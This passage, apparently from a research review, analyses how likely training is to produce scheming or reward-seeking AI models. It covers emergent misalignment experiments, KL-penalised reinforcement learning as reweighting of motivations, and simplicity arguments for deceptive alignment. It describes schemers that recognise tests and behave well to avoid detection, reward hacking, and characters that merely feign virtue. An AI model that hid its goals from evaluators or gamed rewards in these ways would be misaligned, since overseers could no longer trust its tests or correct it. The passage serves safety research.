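A single positive result also leaves a wide range of plausible frequencies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The 95% interval for the frequency of such agents runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. They found this agent by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, so the chance of finding some oddity was much higher than the chance of finding this one.

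The bound applies only to one combination of architecture, training data, training method and test. In the maze experiments, changing the test object from red to green turned a strong majority into a split. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are repeated draws for that model only, and another pretraining run might give a model that responds differently to the same fine-tuning.

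A frequency also differs from a degree of belief. If one run in four produced a schemer, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing none in eleven runs, so that result would be evidence against such a frequency. But an estimate of 25%, like Carlsmith's, could also mean a one-in-four chance that nearly every run of a certain kind produces a schemer. In that case, one run with a reliable test would be almost enough to find out whether that kind of training produces schemers.

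For maze agents, 3,000 runs at 40 GPU minutes each would take 2,000 GPU hours, which is affordable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier models.

### Does the simpler goal win?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended one. They illustrate frequent feedback with a maze in which agents earn reward for opening chests and need a key for each chest. When agents trained with twice as many chests as keys were tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not separately measure how simple either goal was.

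*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured which cue a network learns when several predict the label equally well, though in image classifiers instead of agents. In the training images, each label always went with one colour, one size, one shape and one orientation, so a network could get every label right by using any of the four cues. The test images combined the cues in new ways. The researchers trained three kinds of network (a fully connected one, a convolutional one and a vision transformer) from ten random starting points each. All three kinds relied almost entirely on colour. The convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

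To measure the complexity of a cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn to label images by that cue alone with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match has about a 4% chance of arising by luck.

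They also trained networks to use a single cue, shifted the weights by random amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour kept using it even after large shifts, while those that used orientation switched to colour after smaller ones. By this measure the order was colour, shape, size and orientation, with shape and size swapped from the earlier order.

This is good evidence that simplicity can predict which of several equally valid rules a network learns. The complexity measure is not fully independent of the architecture, because it reflects what convolutional networks can easily represent. This makes it closer to Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity" than Lempel-Ziv complexity is. But networks with two other architectures also relied on the same cue over the others, which counts against a purely circular explanation.

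A second experiment, on photographs of faces, shows how this kind of test can miss the cue that networks rely on most. The networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but the three cues together could not account for their accuracy on images like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. An experiment that tests an agent for two goals could likewise miss a third that it had learned.

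In the maze experiments, a simplicity bias would not favour the red channel over the green one, and on black backgrounds the agents split roughly evenly. This result is compatible with a simplicity bias but does not test it. The conflicting results on colour and shape are a reason to measure the simplicity of the features an agent uses, which may differ from the ones a person would name.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

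Experiments on language models come closer to the goals that concern safety researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. At least two kinds of solution fit such training data: a narrow one, in which the model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before, and a general one, in which it behaves badly across many topics. Why does training so often produce the general solution when the narrow one also fits the data?

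*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that compared the two solutions on efficiency (how small a change to the weights is enough to fit the data) and stability (how well the fit survives perturbations to the weights). On these measures, the general solution was much easier to reach.

Both measures are related to volume. A solution that needs a smaller change is closer to the weights where fine-tuning starts, and one that withstands disturbance probably has a larger local volume. If fine-tuning is more likely to reach solutions with more volume near its starting point, both properties would favour the general solution. Finding out how often training reaches it still requires repeated runs.

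Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that would end at a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They searched for any run that both fitted the training data better than another and behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers, as differences caused by random noise would. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all broad.

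In most cases they also found that broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. This may help reconcile their results with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which found that models usually learn the narrow behaviour first. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. In the models that became broadly misaligned, the difference from the control appeared only after they had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. With GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its default kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The general solution may be the easier way to reach a very low loss, even if a model can learn most of the task without it.

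Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds for each model. Two of the 12 models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, three with only one, and the other seven with neither. For a model that showed none in two runs, the upper bound on the frequency of emergent misalignment is still 78%. The three split results show that the seed can matter for large pretrained models as well as for maze agents.

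The choice of data mattered even more. When the same researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the alignment test. But that test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. How broad the misbehaviour appears therefore depends partly on how closely the test questions resemble the training data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this distance before any fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's internal signals for 822 test prompts and the training prompts, then calculated how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to this average. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset,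 compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures come from the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which probably overstates them somewhat, though the pattern held across many layers.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code format produced significantly less broad misbehaviour than the advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%. The learned solution therefore seems to depend both on how harmful the examples are and on how they resemble other prompts.

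Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows from its training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that one internal feature, which it associates with a "toxic persona", controlled the effect more strongly than any other. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced similar features to stories about villains and domination in web text. Strengthening individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. If the model has already learned a villain character, a small change to its weights could be enough to bring it out.

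Li and colleagues dispute this account. They found that harmful answers became rarer with distance from the training data after fine-tuning, but not when they prompted models to play an evil character. The internal direction associated with misalignment also varied between datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. This is evidence against a single evil character behind every case, though different datasets might still bring out different characters.

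None of these studies measured the description lengths of the narrow and general solutions separately from the model, so they do not show that the model learned the simpler solution. The best predictor, distance in the pretrained model's internal signals, measures similarity rather than description length.

The counts depend heavily on the measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original 2025 study found a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that much of this effect came from differences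 in response length. Once the lengths were comparable, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a maze agent, may well recognise that it is being tested. A schemer that recognises the test has a reason to behave like an intended-goal model, and if it does, the experiment would misclassify it as one.

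Tests for reward-seeking have a related difficulty, because schemers also satisfy the grader in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, later checkpoints should respond more to their beliefs about the grader. Earlier work on the same run found that the model reasoned about graders more as training went on. However, a stronger response to these beliefs does not by itself distinguish reward-seekers from schemers. The four checkpoints also come from one run, so they count as only one sample for estimating how often training produces reward-seeking.

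The effect of missed schemers on the 3/n bound is easy to calculate. Let d be the probability that the test exposes a schemer when there is one. If training produces schemers in a fraction p of runs, the test detects them in a fraction p × d. When none of n runs gives a positive result, the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

With 300 runs and a perfect test, the upper bound is 1%. If the test exposes one schemer in ten, the bound is 10%, and if it exposes one in a hundred, the bound is 100%, which rules out nothing. To estimate d, the fraction of schemers the test exposes, researchers would need models known to be schemers. They could train some deliberately, but those might be easier to expose than schemers that arose on their own. If every schemer recognises the test, d is zero, and more runs will not provide a bound.

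## Pretrained models as the starting point

The maze and CoinRun agents began reinforcement learning with random weights, but developers of today's assistants and coding agents first train a network to predict human text, then usually to imitate example conversations, before applying reinforcement learning. By that stage the network has already learned concepts such as tests, rewards and employers, and it can write in the voice of a helpful colleague or a villain.

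Reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a pretrained model does things it could already do, so the right starting point is the model's own distribution over behaviour rather than the random-weight prior P(f). Unlike P(f), which is spread over many possible networks, this distribution belongs to a single network, so anyone with access to the model can sample from it.

### Reweighting by reward

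Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that discourages the model from drifting away from where it started. Suppose the starting model gives response y to some prompt with probability π₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability π(y), and the response earns reward R(y). Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

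*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another changes J by the difference between their marginal values, and the marginal value of y is

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

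log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). It is also the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact identity: any other π falls short of the best score by β times its KL divergence from π*.

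This has the same form as Bayes' rule, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. The starting model is the prior, and exp(R(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, which now varies smoothly with reward instead of being 1 or 0.

To apply the result to motivations, suppose that every response comes from one of several motivations the starting model can already act on. If each motivation always earns the same reward, adding up the responses gives

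final odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((R_A − R_B)/β)

### A worked example with two motivations

Suppose a coding model, at the start of reinforcement learning, acts on the intended goal in 99% of its responses and seeks reward in the other 1%. If both motivations earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for any β.

Now suppose some of the automated tests are wrong. The reward-seeker passes them anyway and earns 0.1 more reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the odds at the optimum for five penalty strengths, all of which *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used in experiments.

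| β | exp(0.1/β) | Final odds | Reward gap that would make the odds even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 71 to 1 for the intended goal | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 36 to 1 for the intended goal | 0.46 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 8 to 1 for the intended goal | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 222 to 1 for reward-seeking | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^41 to 1 for reward-seeking | 0.0046 |

At β = 0.3, overturning the starting odds would require a reward gap greater than 1, which is impossible on this scale. At β = 0.01, a gap of less than 0.05 is enough. At this lower β, the factor of 333 between Carlsmith's starting odds for scheming and those of Belrose and Pope would correspond to a reward gap of 0.06.

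When rewards vary from one response to the next, the correct weight for a motivation is the average of exp(R/β) over its responses, which can differ a lot from exp(average R/β). Suppose one motivation always earns 0.8 on a task, while another earns 1 on 80% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but with β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of the second motivation relative to the first by almost six, because it can discard the failed attempts and keep the successful ones.

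### When the penalty is weak or absent

As β approaches zero, the responses with the highest reward keep their starting proportions relative to each other, and the probability of all other responses goes to zero. With pass-or-fail rewards, this is the same rule that applied to functions that fit every training example. But responses keep their starting odds only if their rewards are exactly equal. At β = 0.001, if one motivation earns 0.01 more reward than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of 22,000.

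If β is exactly zero, the objective no longer selects among the top-scoring options, since every mixture of them scores the same. The outcome then depends on how training moves. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from a research group that studies what models are like before reinforcement learning, analyses the simplest case. A model chooses among a few options, each with an adjustable score, and plain gradient ascent raises each score at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage over the average reward. For two options with the same reward r,

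rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × (r − average reward)

This is positive whenever the first option is more likely and the model still sometimes fails. The more common option is reinforced more often, so its advantage grows. Suppose a model succeeds from the intended motivation on 6% of attempts, succeeds from a reward-seeking motivation on 4%, and fails on the other 90%. By these equations, the ratio between the two motivations grows from 1.5 to about 4.4 by the time the model succeeds on 90% of attempts, and to about 12 at 99%. The optimum with a penalty would keep the ratio at 1.5.

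Geodesic warns that these dynamics depend on how the toy model represents its choices. Under a different update rule, the natural gradient, the log ratio of two options' probabilities changes at a rate equal to their difference in reward, so options with equal reward keep their starting odds. Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this from equal starting odds, some runs ended with mostly one option and some with mostly the other, and larger steps with smaller batches spread the outcomes further apart.

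When one behavior earns more reward than another, a model can learn the lower-reward behavior first and switch later. Geodesic gave honest attempts at a task an average reward of 0.8, since the model could solve only 80% of the problems, and gave a cheat that always worked a reward of 1. If the cheat was rare at the start, the model first learned to work honestly, then switched to cheating with enough further training. A developer who stopped training early would see a well-behaved model, mostly because the cheat was rare at the start.

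For language models, the evidence on how far reinforcement learning preserves the starting distribution is mixed. *RL's Razor* compared it with supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy on a new task and found that models trained with reinforcement learning consistently forgot less. The paper's explanation is that a model learning from its own responses tends towards solutions close to where it started. Of all the policies that always succeed, the closest one is the starting model restricted to its successes, which keeps the relative odds of equally successful motivations the same. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty on drift often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance.

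Other work focuses on how training can collapse a model's output onto a few kinds of answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, and says the penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test with eight random starting models, all of which ended up giving nearly all valid answers with almost no variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the collapse to the optimum itself, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers receive equal reward. This fits the formula, since equal rewards don't favour an answer that was rare at the start.

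A strong penalty can preserve diversity but limit how many problems a model learns to solve. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a small Qwen model trained with β = 0.3 on the PantryPlan task had a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% of problems when trained with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% when trained with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier.

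The formula also describes an optimum that training may never reach. Suppose a behaviour has a starting probability of one in a trillion and earns 0.5 more reward than its rivals. At β = 0.01, its probability relative to theirs would grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and it would make up almost all responses. But a training run that samples a billion responses has only about a 0.1% chance of sampling it even once.

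### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a more general account in December 2025. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training, or the developers, to select it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some outcome. They intend this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

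To use the model, they draw a graph of causes and effects that runs from the AI's actions, through test results and reward, to the pattern's influence on the deployed AI. They then place a motivation's target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would increase the pattern's influence.

An AI might aim to increase the reward number stored in a log file. If it edits the file and the reward used in training doesn't change, training doesn't strengthen this motivation. If its best option is to pass more tests, the logged number and the training reward both go up, and training does strengthen it. Whether training selects this motivation therefore depends on what the AI can do. A schemer's goal survives because the AI seeks influence after deployment to pursue that goal.

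If reward is the only cause of selection, reward-seekers, schemers and suitable bundles of narrower motivations can all be selected as strongly as possible, but the intended goal usually cannot, because real reward signals contain mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several implicit priors that also affect which motivation results.

| Implicit prior | What it favours | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
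| Imitation of human text | Whatever the pretrained model already tends to do | Models seem to keep much of this behaviour, partly because they never try some profitable cheats |
| Simplicity | Reward-seeking and scheming | One general motivation may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
| Number of goals | Scheming | A great many long-term goals would lead to it |
| Speed | Reward-seeking over scheming, and narrow drives over both | The model can skip the reasoning that leads from a distant goal to the present task |
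| Disuse | Reward-seeking over scheming | A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other tendencies |
| Salience | The intended goal | Written specifications and human concepts may make it prominent |
| Order of learning | Depends on the run | Early patterns can shape which later ones form |

They expect imitation to matter less as developers apply more reinforcement learning, but disuse could matter just as much after long training. They also advise treating the result as a posterior distribution, in which the motivation that training selects most strongly may still be unlikely if its prior was low enough.

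Of these priors, only imitation corresponds directly to π₀ in the reweighting formula. The others mostly concern how gradient descent changes a network, which the formula leaves out. The speed prior comes partly from a transformer's depth, which limits how many reasoning steps it can perform in sequence before producing each word, whatever the reward. One reader objected that speed is not a prior, since slow reasoning should count against a motivation only if it lowers reward. This is true of an explicit penalty on long answers, but not of the depth limit.

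Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before release, because they may change the training if they dislike the results. These tests expose reward-seekers more easily than schemers, so repeated testing can remove the reward-seekers and leave competent schemers, unless developers have another way to identify the schemers. But schemers must correctly judge which opportunities are real and which are traps.

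Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the behavioral selection model omits reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. An AI that reasons about what it wants might change its goals in ways that its training rewards would not predict. Mallen agreed in a 2026 clarification, writing that reflection and deliberation "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". He compared them to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection does not. He also expects AIs' motivations to keep changing after deployment as they gain better memory and ways to communicate. The model is most reliable for the near term, before such processes have much effect.

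### Characters learned from human text

On one account, the imitation prior contains many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate them, because predicting a story or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. In their view, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of the product's behavior. They work at Anthropic and do not claim the idea as new.

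In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as a kind of Bayesian updating. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have written the response and lowers that of characters who would not. Suppose that when a user asks for code without asking for security flaws, a malicious programmer would insert one half the time and a well-meaning programmer would do so once in 500 times. A single example of such flawed code then multiplies the odds of malice by 250. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it and the odds would barely move.

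This second case matches the finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The training outputs are essentially the same with or without that request, so a theory that considered only outputs would struggle to explain the difference in misalignment.

The account also predicts that the prior over goals depends on how often goals appear in stories, as well as how simple they are. When Anthropic staff began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that any later training had encouraged that goal, but paperclips are the standard example in writing about AI takeover.

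Interpretability research provides further support. Strengthening features that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human characters makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal signals that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence may be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret.

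Experiments on pretraining data test the prior more directly. *Alignment Pretraining* added positive material about AI systems to a late stage of pretraining. Models became aligned more often, and the effect persisted through post-training on more than four million assistant examples.

Some findings count against the strict version. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a message in which a user promised to set a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. When asked to continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had changed the model's predictions about a coin even in the user's text.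 Marks and colleagues suggest either that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters or that the network itself has acquired preferences.

Post-training also creates some features that the pretrained network lacked, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Small pretrained models that learned difficult chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities instead of revealing old ones. In the earlier result, harmful answers became rarer with distance from the fine-tuning data, except when the model was prompted to play an evil character, which is also hard to explain by persona selection alone.

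Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. At one extreme, every goal belongs to a simulated character, and the network is as neutral as an operating system. At the other, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for switching characters, so that the whole system pursues something no single character wants, such as keeping users engaged. Marks and colleagues think their account could weaken as reinforcement learning grows, though they did not notice this during 2025, when it grew substantially.

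Even the most complete version would not rule out schemers, since a character can scheme. A comment on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* gives the example of training that rewards appearing virtuous and so selects a character who only pretends to care. Such a character could turn on people after gaining power without any change in its personality.

### Varied tasks and the speed of learning

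If pretrained models seldom reason about reward, what could make reward-seeking common? *Physics of RL*, a toy model published in 2026, proposes that variety in the training tasks could do so. It counts a response as reward-seeking if the model reasons about getting reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the category includes schemers as well as reward-seekers. On each task,

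average reward = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s_R is its average reward when it does, and s_L is its average reward when it relies on local habits suited to that task. Training raises p if s_R is higher than s_L. Each skill also improves faster the more often the model uses it. Since the model rarely reasons about reward at first, it mostly practices its local habits. s_L may then catch up with s_R before p has grown much, at which point training stops raising p.

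*Physics of RL* uses "learnability" to mean the rate at which a skill improves. One motivation can beat another either by earning more reward from the beginning or by starting level and improving faster. The second possibility adds to the behavioral selection model, which had mostly compared how well each motivation scores once the AI is competent at pursuing it. For example, thinking about how a grader works might help a model discover good strategies sooner. One reader suggested the opposite is just as plausible, because a narrow drive may make the best strategy for its task easier to notice.

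When a model trains on many tasks, progress on one can carry over to others. In the main example, the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well, while local habits hardly transfer. Each new task therefore adds to the training pressure that raises p without strengthening the competing local habits. The smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins, called the "critical diversity", rises as the starting value of p falls, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

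A rough calculation shows where such a line could come from. Under plain gradient ascent, while a reasoning pattern's probability p is small, p grows at a rate proportional to the number of tasks times p². The number of tasks the pattern needs to become common before local habits catch up is therefore roughly proportional to 1/p, using the starting value of p. A pattern that starts ten times rarer would need about ten times as many tasks. The reweighting formula leaves out this competition because it treats each prompt separately and describes only the end point.

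Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity gave the same kind of relationship, but they depend on the same assumptions, including that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that skill at a task doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is probably unrealistic. If reward-seeking largely relies on local skills, as another reader suggested, it might add overhead without increasing reward.

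### What could be measured

Developers choose β and record every reward, so both are known within a training run. They can estimate the starting probability of a visible behaviour by sampling. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used 128 samples to estimate how often a model gave the right answer to a problem. It also raised or lowered that probability by fine-tuning before applying reinforcement learning, which shows that experimenters can vary the starting point.

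The same design could work for motivations if researchers could tell which motivation produced each response. Geodesic reports that Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) came close by fine-tuning models to mix several patterns of behaviour. Reinforcement learning then acted on the mixture much as the toy model predicts, and pressure applied in training sometimes failed to carry over to new situations. Because the mixtures were artificial, they do not show how common each motivation is in an ordinary pretrained model.

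*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* obtains known cases in a related way. It describes three versions of an open model with 120 billion weights, each trained to satisfy a different authority on about 34 million tokens of example behaviour. Researchers can use these models to check whether a test detects what it should. But the models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly reward would strengthen one motivation over another.

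*Physics of RL* proposes experiments to measure the remaining quantities. Researchers would choose tasks where reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a model to do it often enough to matter, and train on one task at a time to measure how fast each skill improves and how far it transfers. They would then train on many tasks together to check whether variety lowers the starting probability that reward-seeking needs. Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring features of their first target after a second stage of training, which already gives a small measurement of how long an earlier preference lasts.

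Counts of visible reasoning need careful interpretation. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught models to match each problem with the reasoning pattern best suited to it. When one type of problem dominated the training set, its pattern became much more common in the output, although the model had only become better at choosing among patterns. A rise in reasoning about graders could likewise reflect more tasks on which such reasoning helps.

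Rare motivations are the hardest to measure. If none of 30,000 sampled responses shows reward-seeking, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its starting frequency. With β = 0.01 and a reward advantage of 0.1, a motivation just below that bound would still be about twice as common as the intended goal at the optimum.

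## Turning bits of complexity into odds between goals

Some motivations are too rare to find by sampling a model's responses, so researchers have to calculate a prior probability for them. The usual method estimates how many bits it takes to specify each goal and lowers the probability by a constant factor for each additional bit. Depending on inputs that nobody has measured, this method can estimate that scheming is ten trillion times as likely as the intended goal, or only a hundredth as likely.

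### The formula and its inputs

Let K(g) be the number of bits that specify a goal g, and let the slope a set how fast probability falls with each bit. At a slope of 1, every extra bit halves it. For two classes of goals, A and B, the conversion is

odds of A against B = (Σ 2^(−aK(g)) over g in A ÷ Σ 2^(−aK(g)) over g in B) × (fit of A ÷ fit of B)

The first factor compares the classes before training, and the second compares their fit, meaning how well their goals do in training. A class's fit is the average fit of its goals, weighted by their probability. If a goal must match every training example, its fit is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, a goal's fit is exp(reward/β). When both classes fit equally well, the second factor is 1 and complexity determines the odds.

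| Input | What researchers know about it |
|---|---|
| Which goals belong to each class | Descriptions in words, but no list |
| K(g) for each goal | Rough upper limits, but no measurements |
| The slope a | Close to 1 for small Boolean functions; unmeasured for goals |
| Fit to training | Developers record the reward but can rarely tell which goal earned it |

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines the same two factors without putting numbers on them.

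The slope for functions may not apply to goals. A preference for simple functions may help a learner because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this reason does not apply to goals, since there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. The formula also assumes that a goal has a complexity of its own, which some researchers deny.

Even someone who grants that assumption has to choose a way of counting bits. Carlsmith distinguishes "re-writing simplicity", the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python, from "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters the network uses to implement that algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to work with.

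### Hubinger's decomposition

The best-known version of the calculation is in Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), which compares three kinds of model. The first has the intended goal written out inside it, the second has a pointer to some description of that goal in its knowledge of the world, and the third is a schemer. Hubinger names them after Christ, who wants what God wants, Martin Luther, who consults the Bible, and Pascal, who obeys for fear of punishment. Christs and Luthers are both intended-goal models.

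Hubinger then splits each model into three parts:

total complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

The optimisation procedure is the part that works out how to achieve a goal. All three models must understand the world and carry out the same tasks, so Hubinger treats the first two parts as equal, and they cancel when we divide one model's probability by another's. He also assumes that developers have trained on every example that could expose a wrong goal. All three models then perform perfectly in training, so the fit ratio is 1.

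The remaining complexity is in the goal. A Christ's goal is as complex as the full training objective. A Luther needs only the simplest pointer that always leads to the right thing. A Pascal, the schemer, can have any long-term goal, so it needs only the simplest one. If developers make the objective more complicated, the Christ and the Luther become more complex but the Pascal does not, so at some point the Pascal becomes the simplest of the three.

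Hubinger compares only the simplest member of each class. This is a good approximation when that member holds most of the class's probability, but many complex members can together have as much probability as the simplest one. At slope 1, for example, 2^40 goals of 50 bits each have the same total probability as one goal of 10 bits.

The size of the gap matters as much as its direction. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning they need that many bits of selection against scheming to break even. Ten bits would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 against them, and Hubinger thinks something like training several models together might be enough to overcome that. Ten thousand bits would put the odds at a number with about 3,000 zeros to 1, and might require a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger leaves open in the talk which figure is closer.

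Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, objected to the step where everything but the goal cancels. A schemer does well in training by working out the training objective and pursuing it, so its world model must contain a specification of that objective and some way of referring to it. An intended-goal model can use the same reference as its goal. Either the schemer's world model is more complex than the intended-goal model's, or both models already have the reference and the intended goal adds almost no complexity.

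The objection depends on the weights already containing a concept of the training objective. The most compressed network possible might store little more than the laws of physics and work out everything else while running. It would then have no stored concept of the training objective to point to, and specifying one could take many bits. Today's language models do store many human concepts, so Kirk's picture seems closer to the truth for them.

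### How long is a pointer?

Carlsmith tries to put numbers on these costs, beginning with the concept itself. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters:

0.01 × 10^12 ÷ 10^4 = 10^6

Carlsmith offers this figure as a conservative upper limit, though strictly it limits only the average, and a particular concept could take more parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of its goal would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

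A schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to act honest. The comparison between goals should therefore count only the extra complexity of pursuing a concept the model already has. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it is not obvious that someone who understands both needs a more complex mind to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

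Pointers could still differ in length if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with simpler ones first. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355, so wabi-sabi would take "a few more bits" to specify. The first number takes about 4 bits to write and the second about 17. At slope 1, those 13 extra bits would make pleasure more than 8,000 times as likely to become the goal.

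Carlsmith considers this the best form of the simplicity argument for scheming. If the intended goal is at location 12,634 and even one goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred, the schemer has the shorter pointer. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone should rely on the database picture, and sees no clear reason why concepts that are simple to store should be simple to point to.

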